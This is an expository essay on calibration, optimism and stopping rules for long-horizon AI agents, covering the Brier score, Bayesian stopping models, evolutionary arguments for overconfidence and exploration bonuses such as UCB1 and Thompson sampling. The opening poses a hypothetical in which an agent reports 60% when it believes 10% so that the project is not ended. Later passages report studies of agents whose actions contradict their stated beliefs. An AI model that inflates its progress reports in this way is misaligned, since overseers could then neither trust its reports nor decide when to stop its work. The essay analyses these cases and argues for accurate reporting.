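# Calibrated honesty and useful optimism in long-horizon AI agents

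## What calibration and optimism mean for an agent that acts

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues one task through many dependent steps, over hours or days. It may write and debug a large program, or search the literature and run experiments to settle a research question. Most are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line, while other software feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. The agent has to estimate its chance of success, decide whether to keep going, and tell people how the work stands. Its estimate should be accurate, but optimism may also help, because an agent that expects to fail may never try an approach that would have worked.

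Suppose a research group gives an agent eight hours of computing time to find out why a climate simulation drifts after 400 simulated years. Four hours in, the agent has ruled out some explanations, is testing another, and puts its chance of finding the cause at 10%. The group asks how the work is going. Answering "60%" would keep the project going, but might lead the group to plan around a result that never comes. If the agent truthfully says "10%", the group may end the project.

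Stopping could be a mistake. If the answer is worth fifty hours of computing to the group, a 10% chance of it is worth five, which is more than the four hours left. If the answer is worth only twenty hours, the chance is worth two and the agent should stop. So a low estimate alone doesn't determine whether to stop, and an agent could in principle say 10% and carry on. It is unclear whether real agents can do both, because an agent that believes its chance is 10% may search less widely and quit sooner than one that believes it is 60%.

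### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard definition of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events to which he assigns a 30% probability happen. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so it can't be checked on a single one. If the agent estimates a 10% chance of success on a hundred occasions, it should succeed on about ten of them.

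When an agent estimates a probability partway through a task, the estimate needs a clearly defined event. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) uses the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. The estimate could instead be the probability that the current step is correct, but long tasks usually allow many routes to a solution, so "correct" has no clear meaning for a single step.

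An agent's overconfidence is the amount by which its average stated probability of success exceeds its actual success rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on average but succeeded 22% of the time, an overconfidence of 55 percentage points.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures, whatever the average level. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher probability, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration does not guarantee discrimination. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes datasets on which a model's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or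 wrong, which can happen even when its average confidence roughly matches its accuracy.

The Brier score measures both properties. Brier (1950) proposed it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that a badly designed score would lead to forecasters "playing the system" by writing down something other than what they expected. For yes-or-no events, the modern version squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), then averages over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones. By his method, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42.

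Here are three invented agents forecasting the same four tasks, of which one succeeds.

| | Outcome | Base-rate agent | Sharp agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | success | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Task 2 | failure | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Task 3 | failure | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Task 4 | failure | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Mean stated probability | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| AUC | | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
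| Brier score | | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.370 |
| of which calibration | | 0 | 0.030 | 0.370 |
| of which refinement | | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |

The sharp agent's score is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.03. The last two rows split each score into a calibration part and a refinement part. Both parts group the forecasts by stated number, with f as the share of successes in a group. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated number and f. The refinement part is the average of f(1 − f), which is zero when every group contains only successes or only failures.

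The overconfident agent has the worst score but ranks the tasks perfectly. Its user could correct its forecasts by learning that "70%" from this agent means failure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Step Matters* that relabelling forecasts without changing their order leaves the AUC unchanged. The base-rate agent can't be corrected this way because its four forecasts are identical, so relabelling them can't separate the tasks.

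Yet on calibration alone, the base-rate agent ranks ahead of the sharp one. Four tasks is a tiny sample, but a larger one does not remove the problem. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved that on the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing varied forecasts with their average never increases the error and often reduces it. In their example, the true probabilities lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each one exactly gets a measured error of at least one third, while a forecaster who always says 50% gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They also constructed a measure without this flaw. A developer who graded agents only on one of the older measures would select for the agent that gives the same forecast every time.

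DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, calls this character the "useless forecaster", who is perfectly calibrated but only repeats what one already thought. DeGroot ranks calibrated experts by asking whether one could imitate B's forecasts by adding random noise to A's. If so, A is at least as refined as B, and anyone choosing between them should listen to A, whatever the decision. Every calibrated expert is at least as refined as the useless forecaster. In the climate case, an agent that solves a quarter of such problems would say 25% at the start, 25% on discovering that the crucial data were missing, and 25% after finding the answer. It would be well calibrated over many tasks, but neither the agent nor the group could use the number to decide when to stop.

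The Brier score avoids this, and it also makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who wants a good score. Suppose the true chance is p and the agent states c. With probability p the penalty is (1 − c)², and otherwise it is c², so the expected penalty comes to

p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term does not depend on what the agent says, and the second is zero only when c equals p. If the true chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for saying 10%, 0.25 for a reassuring 50%, and 0.10 for saying 0%. A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true probability. However, the derivation assumes that p stays fixed as c varies, so it would not hold as it stands if saying 50% made success more likely.

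### What the agent acts on and what it says

The climate agent's reported belief is the number it gives the group. Its action-guiding estimate is whatever number or internal state determines what it does next, and this need not be a belief.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, the estimate that guides action is usually a value estimate. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the value of a state as the total reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onward. If the only reward is 1 for success, with no discount for delay and no penalty for effort, value is the chance of success, and the agent's 10% estimate should match its value estimate of 0.1. If there is a penalty for each hour of work, the two numbers differ. Value also depends on how the agent will behave later, so the climate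 agent's chance of success is not 10% if it is going to quit in five minutes.

A stopping rule is the condition under which an agent gives up on a task or an approach. It may use a probability, as in "stop when the expected gain no longer justifies going on", or only a fixed limit, as in "stop after eight hours". Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know well, rather than repeating those that have worked best so far. Sutton and Barto treat the balance between the two as a dilemma without a general solution, since an agent that does only one of them fails. One common device is an exploration bonus, which the designer adds to the value of little-tried options so that the agent tries them.

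Two studies suggest that in the most capable language models, the reported belief is close to the estimate that guides action. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the model relied only on the stated probability, its decision should add no further information about who was ill. It did add some, though little in the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, including screening for kidney disease. For highly capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the held-out answers well, and a plainly stated probability was a fairly good measure of that number.

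An agent's actions can still contradict its stated beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three moves in which a mid-sized open model, finding its way through a small maze drawn in text, correctly reported a wall in its path and walked into it. Three moves by one model prove little about how often this happens. But the more reassuring results come from single decisions about a patient or a game, and they may not hold for an agent four hours into a search.

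### Three kinds of optimism

People who say an agent should be more optimistic may mean any of three things. Task optimism is a high estimate of the chance of finishing the task by some route. Option optimism is a high estimate of the value of options the agent has hardly tried. Path optimism is a high estimate of how well the agent's current approach will work.

Their effects differ, and a single reported number can hide which one is present. Suppose the climate agent gives the explanation it is testing a 4% chance of being right and provable in time, and gives 3% to each of two others that it has not looked at. If these chances are independent and there is time for all three, they combine to just under 10%. Now inflate the estimates in two ways:

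- Raise the current explanation from 4% to 36% and leave the others alone. The total is about 40%, and the agent spends its remaining hours where it already is.
- Raise each untested explanation from 3% to 21% and leave the current one alone. The total is again about 40%, and the agent drops what it is doing to try something new.

An agent with pure task optimism would believe the 40% without changing the three underlying estimates. The numbers would be inconsistent, but a system may well store the two kinds separately, with nothing to make them agree. Such an agent starts more readily and persists longer, and it still goes through the explanations in the same order.

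So option optimism helps an agent explore, but path optimism can make it explore less. An agent that overrates an untried option corrects the error by trying it. An agent that overrates its current path learns about that path if feedback arrives, but learns nothing about the alternatives.

Experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Li and colleagues had agents answer hard questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches while the agent changed direction twice, jumped to 85% when it opened the right man's page, and ended at 95%. The 55% reflected how one line of search was going and showed very little about the task as a whole. In this run's benchmark, 87% of runs had at least one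 change of direction and the average was 8.5 per run, though the counting method missed about a quarter of the changes. The correlation between stated confidence and final correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for path optimism inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They wrote conversations in which a model guesses at a hidden rule until it finds it, then compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity just before and just after the text that satisfied the rule. The difference gave a direction in the model's internal space, which they read as its estimate that the current strategy will work. Pushing the model along that direction while it solved competition mathematics problems made it backtrack less often, and pushing it the other way made it backtrack more. This is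 what one would expect if path optimism suppresses exploration, although each run was a single stretch of reasoning in a small model, far shorter than a day's work.

### Why length matters

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, counts as long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite had too few tasks of that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's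 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

On a short task, the result soon corrects a wrong estimate, but on a long one the agent may work for hours before anything shows whether its approach was sound. This delay also affects training. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Judging whether an approach is worth another day of work may therefore be among the skills an agent has had the least chance to learn.

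Early failure is also weak evidence that a task is impossible. METR ran an agent built on GPT-5, which succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert about two hours and 17 minutes, several times on each task in its suite. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and solved the rest on only some runs. If it succeeds half the time on that last third, then after one failed run on a task in this range, there is still a one-in-three chance that it can solve the task. An agent that took its first failure as proof that a task was impossible would abandon many tasks it could finish.

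But every further step takes time and money, and a hopeless attempt keeps using both until something ends it. How much harm a wrong turn does also depends on the work. Li and colleagues note that an agent searching the web can switch to another line of search without lasting consequences, whereas a coding agent creates and changes files as it works. A coding agent that follows a bad approach for six hours loses that time and may also have to undo what it built before it can try anything else.

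## How long a calibrated agent should keep trying

After a run of failures, an agent can't tell whether it has been unlucky or whether the task is impossible. A simple model shows how long it should keep trying. Let p be the probability that the task is solvable. If the task is solvable, each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others; otherwise, every attempt fails. Success is worth V, each attempt uses resources worth c, and the agent may stop at any time.

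### The stopping rule

Each failure makes it less likely that the task is solvable. After n failures in a row, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

pₙ = p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p].

The top line is the chance that the task is solvable and the agent has failed n times anyway. The bottom line is the total chance of n failures. The next attempt succeeds with probability pₙq, so it is worth making as long as

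pₙ × q × V > c.

The agent only needs to consider the next attempt. Because pₙ only falls, if the next attempt isn't worth making, no later one will be. The agent should therefore stop once pₙ falls to c/(qV), a break-even level that depends on the stakes and not on how hopeful the agent was at the start.

With p = 0.3, q = 0.05, V = 1000 and c = 3, the break-even level is 3/50, or 6%. A calibrated agent's estimate that the task is solvable starts at 30%, falls to 13% after 20 failures, and drops below 6% after 38, so it makes at most 38 attempts. Its chance of finishing is lower, since it may stop before it finds the solution. That chance is 26% at the outset, 8% after 20 failures, and 0.3% just before the 38th attempt. The agent should still carry on at each of these points. After 20 failures, continuing has an expected net value of about 29, and even the 38th attempt has an expected return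 of 3.02, slightly more than c.

A plan of up to N attempts has an expected gain of

pV[1 − (1 − q)ᴺ] − c{(1 − p)N + p[1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]/q}.

The first term is the reward times the chance of earning it. The curly brackets contain the expected number of attempts. The agent makes all N attempts if the task is unsolvable, but fewer on average if it is solvable, because it stops when it succeeds. For N = 38, the gain is 257 − 95 = 162.

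### Which mistake is cheaper

The next case compares attempts that cost 3 with attempts that cost 13 when the agent misjudges p but the true value stays at 0.3. At a cost of 13, the break-even level rises to 26%.

| Initial belief that the task is solvable | Most attempts at cost 3 | Expected gain | Most attempts at cost 13 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 20 | 139 | 0 | 0 |
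| 30% (calibrated) | 38 | 162 | 4 | 5 |
| 60% | 62 | 140 | 29 | −92 |

When attempts use few resources, the agent that believes 60% makes up to 24 attempts too many. These raise its chance of success from 26% to 29%, which isn't worth the resources they use, but the agent still gains 140. The agent that believes 5% never starts, so it forgoes the full 162 it could have gained. When attempts use a lot of resources, the optimist gains 97 less than the calibrated agent, and the pessimist only 5 less. So whether it is safer to be too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on the stakes.

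The 15% row complicates the usual case for optimism. An agent that estimates half the true probability loses about as much as one that estimates double, even when each attempt uses few resources. The agent loses heavily only when it is so pessimistic that it never tries, and then it also gets no results that could correct its estimate.

Optimism about q can instead make an agent less persistent, because it leads the agent to expect quick success. An agent that has p right but thinks each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, when the true figure is 5%, treats every failure as strong evidence that the task is impossible. At a cost of 3, it gives up after 15 attempts and gains about 120.

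The calibrated agent does best in both cost columns because the rule maximises expected gain when its probabilities are right. The model assumes that an agent's confidence doesn't affect its performance, which isn't always true.

### The evolutionary argument for biased beliefs

Some psychologists and biologists have drawn a different lesson from unequal costs. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, set out error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours a bias towards whichever mistake has usually been cheaper. Their standard example is a walker who sees something long and thin in the grass. The walker should treat it as a snake if

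P(evidence | snake) / P(evidence | stick) > [P(stick) / P(snake)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If there are nine sticks for every snake, and the loss is 1 for jumping away needlessly and 50 for missing a snake, the right-hand side is 9/50, or 0.18. The walker should therefore jump even when the evidence is five times as likely with a stick as with a snake.

Haselton and Nettle apply the same reasoning to hope. They argue that an unrealistically positive belief works better than an accurate or negative one when failure does little harm and success is valuable. They expect people to be optimistic about what their own efforts can achieve and fearful of outside threats. For example, they cite a finding that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

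The table contradicts the claim that the positive belief beats the accurate one. Attempts at a cost of 3 are the situation Haselton and Nettle describe, and the accurate agent still earns 22 more than the optimist. The disagreement arises largely because they define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. By that definition, a walker who jumps has adopted the belief that there is a snake. But the costs in the example justify jumping whenever the probability of a snake is above 1 in 51, so the walker could jump while knowing that the thing is almost certainly a stick.

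McKay and Efferson (2010) make this objection at length in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. They distinguish biased behaviour, in which one kind of mistake outnumbers the other, from biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports. If wrongly holding back is z times as bad as wrongly acting, an agent that always takes the better option needs a probability of success of only 1/(1 + z) to act. That is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, 25% when z is 3, and 1% when z is 99. In their example, a man in a bar knows that 2% of women will welcome his approach, and a 1% chance is enough to make approaching worthwhile. He approaches every woman and is rejected 98% of the time, even though his belief about his chances is accurate.

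They make the same argument about the finding that people expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they do. Getting ready too early is safer than too late, but it is better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and choose to get ready early.

Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. In the stopping model, an agent that believes p is 60% makes up to 62 attempts. A calibrated agent that values success at 3,300 instead of 1,000 also makes up to 62. An observer who counts attempts can't tell the two agents apart without knowing how much each one values success.

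McKay and Efferson do accept that false beliefs can be useful. If something prevents a creature from forming accurate beliefs, perhaps because the brain tissue needed would use too much energy, it does better to err in the less harmful direction. They think error management theory needs this constraint as an assumption and had left it out.

### Overconfidence in contests

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2011, presents a model in which overconfident individuals outcompete others. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the prize. Each judges the other's strength with some error and may also overrate or underrate its own. An individual claims the prize whenever it thinks it is the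 stronger.

Suppose the error in judging a rival is always the same size and equally likely to go either way. If the prize is worth more than one and a half times the harm from a fight, a population is stable only if everybody overrates themselves by exactly the size of that error. If the prize is worth less than a third of the harm, an underconfident population is stable. In between, overconfident and underconfident types can coexist, and an unbiased population can also last if the errors are small. If the errors instead vary in size along a bell curve, overconfidence is stable when the ratio of prize to harm is above about 0.7, underconfidence is stable below that ratio, and accuracy is stable only at it. Greater uncertainty about rivals makes the best bias larger.

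Overconfidence is an advantage in this model because some stronger rivals hold back, and an overconfident individual then collects prizes it would have lost in a fight. Individuals can't see each other's confidence, so bluffing plays no part. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) later let bluffing evolve alongside overconfidence among players linked in a network, and found that the shape of the network affected how both spread. Most long-horizon tasks have no rival who might back down. A bug doesn't become easier to fix because the agent is confident, though an agent that negotiates or bids for its owner would face something closer to the model's contest.

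The model also depends on its decision rule. Individuals compare only strengths, not the value of the prize or the losses from a fight, so they can claim more often when prizes are large only by misjudging their own strength. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated the expected outcome, under particular assumptions, and compared it with a required risk premium. They see the bias as a short-cut to the same behaviour.

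Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, replied that explanations of this kind still lacked something essential. Castellano (2014), in *Bayes’ rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, explains that Johnson and Fowler fix the decision rule and ask which bias suits it, whereas Marshall and colleagues want theorists to work out the best rule from the problem itself. Outside contests, the best rule is to estimate the probabilities without bias and then use the payoffs to decide what to do. Marshall and colleagues accept that a biased judgment can be optimal, and they want theories to include the limits of the mechanisms that produce behaviour.

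Castellano's own model shows how payoffs can affect a decision without distorting the estimate. A female animal observes a possible mate repeatedly and adds up the evidence that he is good enough. She accepts him when the total reaches an upper limit and rejects him when it reaches a lower one. The harm from accepting a poor mate and from rejecting a good one determines the two limits but doesn't change how she weighs the evidence.

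Johnson and Fowler, with two co-authors, defended the bias in *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), which appeared in the same journal issue as the reply. They grant that a creature able to estimate losses and probabilities accurately could manage its errors by acting cautiously. But they argue that brains often lack the information or can't process it, and that a bias may need fewer resources, work faster, or evolve more easily from what is already there. A workable bias may also persist under selection because every route to a better design passes through worse ones.

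These are reasons evolution might produce a false belief, but they give a designer little reason to choose one. A developer can build the time and resources an attempt takes directly into the stopping rule. But if training rewards an agent only for what it does, the agent may learn to persist by overestimating its chances of success just as easily as by following a better rule.

### Long shots taken knowingly

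The reply to error management depends on an agent being able to believe its chances are poor and act boldly anyway. Julia Galef, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning, thinks humans can do this, though many people doubt it. In *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, she argues against what she calls the "self-belief model of motivation", in which people must be certain of success to work hard enough for it.

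Galef's main examples are company founders. Jeff Bezos estimated that about 10% of internet startups succeeded, adjusted upwards for his idea and abilities, and gave Amazon a 30% chance. Elon Musk gave SpaceX about a 10% chance. In *Book Review* (2021), a discussion of Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, Scott Alexander adds that Bezos told investors there was a 70% chance they would lose all their money.

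Galef explains their persistence by expected value. A bet that pays $1,000 if a die shows six and costs $1 otherwise will probably lose, but it is worth about $166 on average. She adds that a life contains many such bets. Someone who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

These founders succeeded without being certain they would, but their success isn't evidence that accuracy serves founders as well as overconfidence does, because nobody has counted the founders who knew the odds and gave up in the second year. The host, Spencer Greenberg, recalls a venture capitalist who told him that expected value never works as motivation and that founders have to believe completely. That is one investor's opinion, but a few famous successes can't refute it as a claim about most founders.

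Galef acknowledges that expected value isn't what usually motivates people from day to day. They work towards this week's product launch or deal with the latest emergency, and the calculation matters when they decide whether to begin or when they step back to review their choices. So her founders had a reason to start and a separate source of daily effort. An agent whose effort on each step rose and fell with its estimate of final success would lack that separate source.

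Low confidence can also improve the choice of what to do next. Alexander retells Galef's story of Intel, whose executives admitted to each other that they probably couldn't beat Japanese firms at making memory chips, and switched to microprocessors. They stayed committed to making money but gave up on one way of doing it. Optimism about memory chips would have made that harder.

An agent has to know the payoffs to reason as Galef recommends. Bezos asked himself how he would feel at 80 if he had tried and failed, and Musk considered whether failure would ruin him. A software agent told only to fix a bug has p and perhaps q, but not V, and it may not know what an hour of its time costs. Unless someone supplies these figures, the agent has to ask for them or guess.

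The agent also has to look ahead. The one-step rule was safe in the stopping model because prospects could only get worse. But suppose there is a setup cost of 20 before the first attempt, such as the hours needed to get an unfamiliar program running. An agent that considers only its next move compares a total cost of 23 with an expected return of 15 and refuses, even though the full plan of up to 38 attempts is worth 162 − 20 = 142. The one-step rule can also stop an agent too soon when it learns from failures, because q then rises as it continues. Long tasks often involve both setup costs and learning from failures, so a well-calibrated agent that looks only one step ahead would still turn down many that were worth doing.

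### Quitting at a fixed level of confidence

A cruder agent might ignore payoffs and quit whenever its probability that the task is solvable falls below a fixed level, say 20%. If it starts with an accurate belief of 30%, it makes at most 11 attempts, whatever they cost. If each attempt costs 3, that is far too few, and the agent gains about 98 when it could have gained 162. If each costs 13, it is too many, and the agent loses about 4 when it could have gained 5. The break-even levels are 6% and 26%, so no single level is right for both. The agent also wouldn't try a task that had a 10% chance of being solvable, even for an enormous reward.

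Optimism can make up for this agent's bad rule, much as overconfidence helps Johnson and Fowler's contestants. If the agent starts with an inflated confidence of 60%, it makes up to 35 attempts before its confidence drops below 20%. At a cost of 3, it gains about 162, almost exactly what the calibrated agent with the proper rule gains. A developer who then corrected the agent's confidence but not its rule would cut the gain from 162 to 98, and might conclude that calibration had made the agent worse at its job.

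The inflated belief stops helping when attempts cost more. At a cost of 13 per attempt, it increases the loss from 4 to 133. To keep the agent persistent on low-cost attempts without this risk, the developer would have to correct the belief and replace the fixed 20% threshold with c/(qV).

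## Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning

In the stopping model, the agent had a single approach and only had to decide when to give it up. An agent with several approaches also has to choose between them, and the one that looks best so far may look that way only because of luck. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked on this choice for decades. Their best-known answer is to treat options that have rarely been tried as better than the evidence suggests.

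The simplest version is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its own pick. Each option has a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 half the time and option B does so 60% of the time. A greedy agent tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A gives a reward of 1 on its first trial and B gives 0. B's average is then 0, and A's will always be above 0 because of that first reward, so the agent never tries B again.

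Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not always picking the best option. If option A's expected reward is 0.1 below the best option's, an agent stuck on A loses 0.1 per trial, or 100,000 over a million trials. More trials don't help, because the agent learns only about A.

One remedy is to start with optimistic initial values. Suppose the designer credits each option with ten imaginary successes. After the same unlucky start, A's average is 11/11 and B's is 10/11 (0.91). If A then fails twice in a row, its average drops to 0.85 and the agent returns to B. The designer inflates these estimates deliberately, whereas Q-learning, a common method for learning values, produces overestimates by accident. But the imaginary successes carry less weight with every trial, and the agent can still abandon B for good if B has a bad enough run as they fade.

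### UCB1

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published UCB1 in 2002. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". The method leaves the averages alone and adds a separate bonus. The agent tries every option once. At each later trial t, it gives every option the score

mean + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that option, and picks the highest. Trying an option shrinks its bonus. While the agent tries other things, ln t keeps growing slowly, so every option eventually gets another chance.

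Here is one choice at t = 100:

| | Trials | Mean | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 90 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Option B | 10 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The agent picks B. If B keeps giving a reward 40% of the time, the agent picks it 44 times in a row before returning to A.

A score of 1.36 can't be an estimate of B's success rate, because no probability exceeds 1. It is a true upper limit on that rate, but an uninformative one. The agent uses the score only to rank the options. If someone asks how often B has succeeded, the agent can still answer 40%, because the mean and the bonus are separate numbers.

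The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the chance that an option's true mean exceeds its average over n trials by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Substituting the bonus for ε makes this bound t⁻⁴, which is one in 100 million at t = 100, so the true mean almost certainly lies below the score.

This is also why regret grows slowly. Suppose an option is worse than the best one by a gap Δ. The best option's score is almost certainly at least its true mean. The worse option's average is almost certainly no more than one bonus above its true mean, so its score is no more than two bonuses above. The agent therefore picks it only while two bonuses cover the gap:

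2√(2 ln t / n) ≥ Δ, which means n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ².

Each pick of the worse option loses Δ, so that option adds at most about 8 ln t / Δ to the regret, plus a constant for the rare trials on which a confidence limit fails. With a gap of 0.1 and a million trials, the agent picks the worse option at most about 11,000 times and loses at most about 1,100. Nine million more trials raise that maximum loss by less than 200.

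Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no method can do fundamentally better, because any rule that performs well on every bandit problem must keep trying the worse options, with the number of trials growing logarithmically over time. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum as about 2 ln t / Δ² trials of each worse option when rewards are normally distributed with variance 1.

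### When the untried option is many steps away

Unlike in a bandit problem, an agent's actions in a long task change what it can do next, and untried options may be many steps away. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, handles this by planning with a deliberately overoptimistic model. The agent treats an action in a given situation as unknown until it has tried it a set number of times, and plans as if every unknown action led to the highest possible reward from then on. If the plan avoids unknown actions, the agent earns close to the best reward available. Otherwise, it tries an unknown action and uses the result to improve its model. The number of unknown actions is finite, so this exploration eventually ends.

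Count-based bonuses exaggerate rewards less. The designer typically adds β/√N to the reward for an action the agent has tried N times, where β sets the strength of the bonus.

In either method, an untried action must also make the steps leading to it more appealing. Suppose the action is behind a door at the end of a corridor with 20 junctions, all familiar to the agent, and a wrong turn at any of them leads back to the start. An agent that considers only the bonus on its next action finds none in the corridor, and if it chooses between two turnings at random at each junction, it reaches the door about once in a million attempts. But if it treats the bonus as a reward and learns values from it, the value of each junction includes the value of the next. With a discount of 5% per step, a bonus of 1 behind the door is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, at the start. The climate agent needs to look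 ahead in the same way when an unexamined explanation takes three hours of data preparation to test.

Designers can also make distant bonuses too large. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) points out that when an agent is equally uncertain about the reward at each of H steps, the variances add up, so its uncertainty about the total is √H times its uncertainty about one step. Many algorithms add the bonuses instead, which makes the total H times the one-step bonus. On a path of 100 steps, the total is then 100 times the one-step bonus when it should be 10 times, and the agent explores long paths simply because they are long.

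### Exploring from accurate beliefs

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores without exaggerating how good any option is. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate. Before each choice, it draws one success rate from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. In the earlier example with options A and B at t = 100, an agent that began by considering every success rate equally likely picks B about 29% of the time. This equals the probability it gives to B being the better option.

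Bayes-adaptive planning works out what information is worth. Suppose a safe option pays 0.55 every time, and the agent knows nothing about a new option, so it expects 0.5 from it. With one trial left, it should take the safe option. With two left, it can try the new option first and keep it only if it pays. A success would raise its estimate to 2/3, while a failure would lower it to 1/3 and send it back to the safe option. The expected total is

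0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108,

compared with 1.10 for playing safe twice. The agent should try the new option even though it expects less from it on the next trial, and its expectation is accurate.

The Gittins index turns this reasoning into a score for each option. It compares the option with a fixed reward that the agent could switch to at any time and would then receive on every later trial. The index is the size of that reward at which the agent would be equally happy to switch now or to try the option first. For the unknown option above, it is about 0.70 if each trial counts for 10% less than the one before. The extra 0.20 over the mean works like a bonus, but it is calculated from the agent's probabilities without changing them. In the 1970s John Gittins proved that always picking the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent, only the picked option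 changes, and the discount is constant. The proof no longer applies if switching between options carries a setup penalty or if one action affects the prospects of another, and both are common in long tasks.

Without those conditions, the agent has to plan for every record of results it could end up with. With 100 trials, there are 176,851 possible final records for two options and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten. Thompson sampling avoids this planning, but the agent still needs realistic distributions to draw from. The usual way to get them from a neural network is to train several copies and see where they disagree, which Zhang and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for large language models.

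An agent can explore without false beliefs, but besides an accurate estimate, it needs to know how uncertain that estimate is and whether it will have later chances to use what it learns. An average of 40% over ten trials can justify another trial when the same average over 10,000 would not. False optimism can still save computation, as in R-max, which replaces an intractable calculation with a simple overestimate of reward. Defenders of evolved bias made a similar argument about brains.

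### Where optimism fails

Some designers reward an agent for reaching situations that it failed to predict. This works if the agent's predictions improve with experience. But a television showing random static never becomes predictable, and an agent with this bonus may watch it indefinitely. Count-based bonuses fail in the same way if the agent counts each pattern of static as a new situation. The climate agent could have the same problem with a simulation that has random starting conditions, because its output differs on every run and contains no information about the drift. UCB1 avoids this problem because its bonus depends on the number of trials and not on how surprising the results were.

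Optimism also fails when there are too many options. UCB1 starts by trying every option once, so with more options than trials it never gets past this step. A language model that chooses from 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token replies, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Such an agent needs prior knowledge of which options are worth trying.

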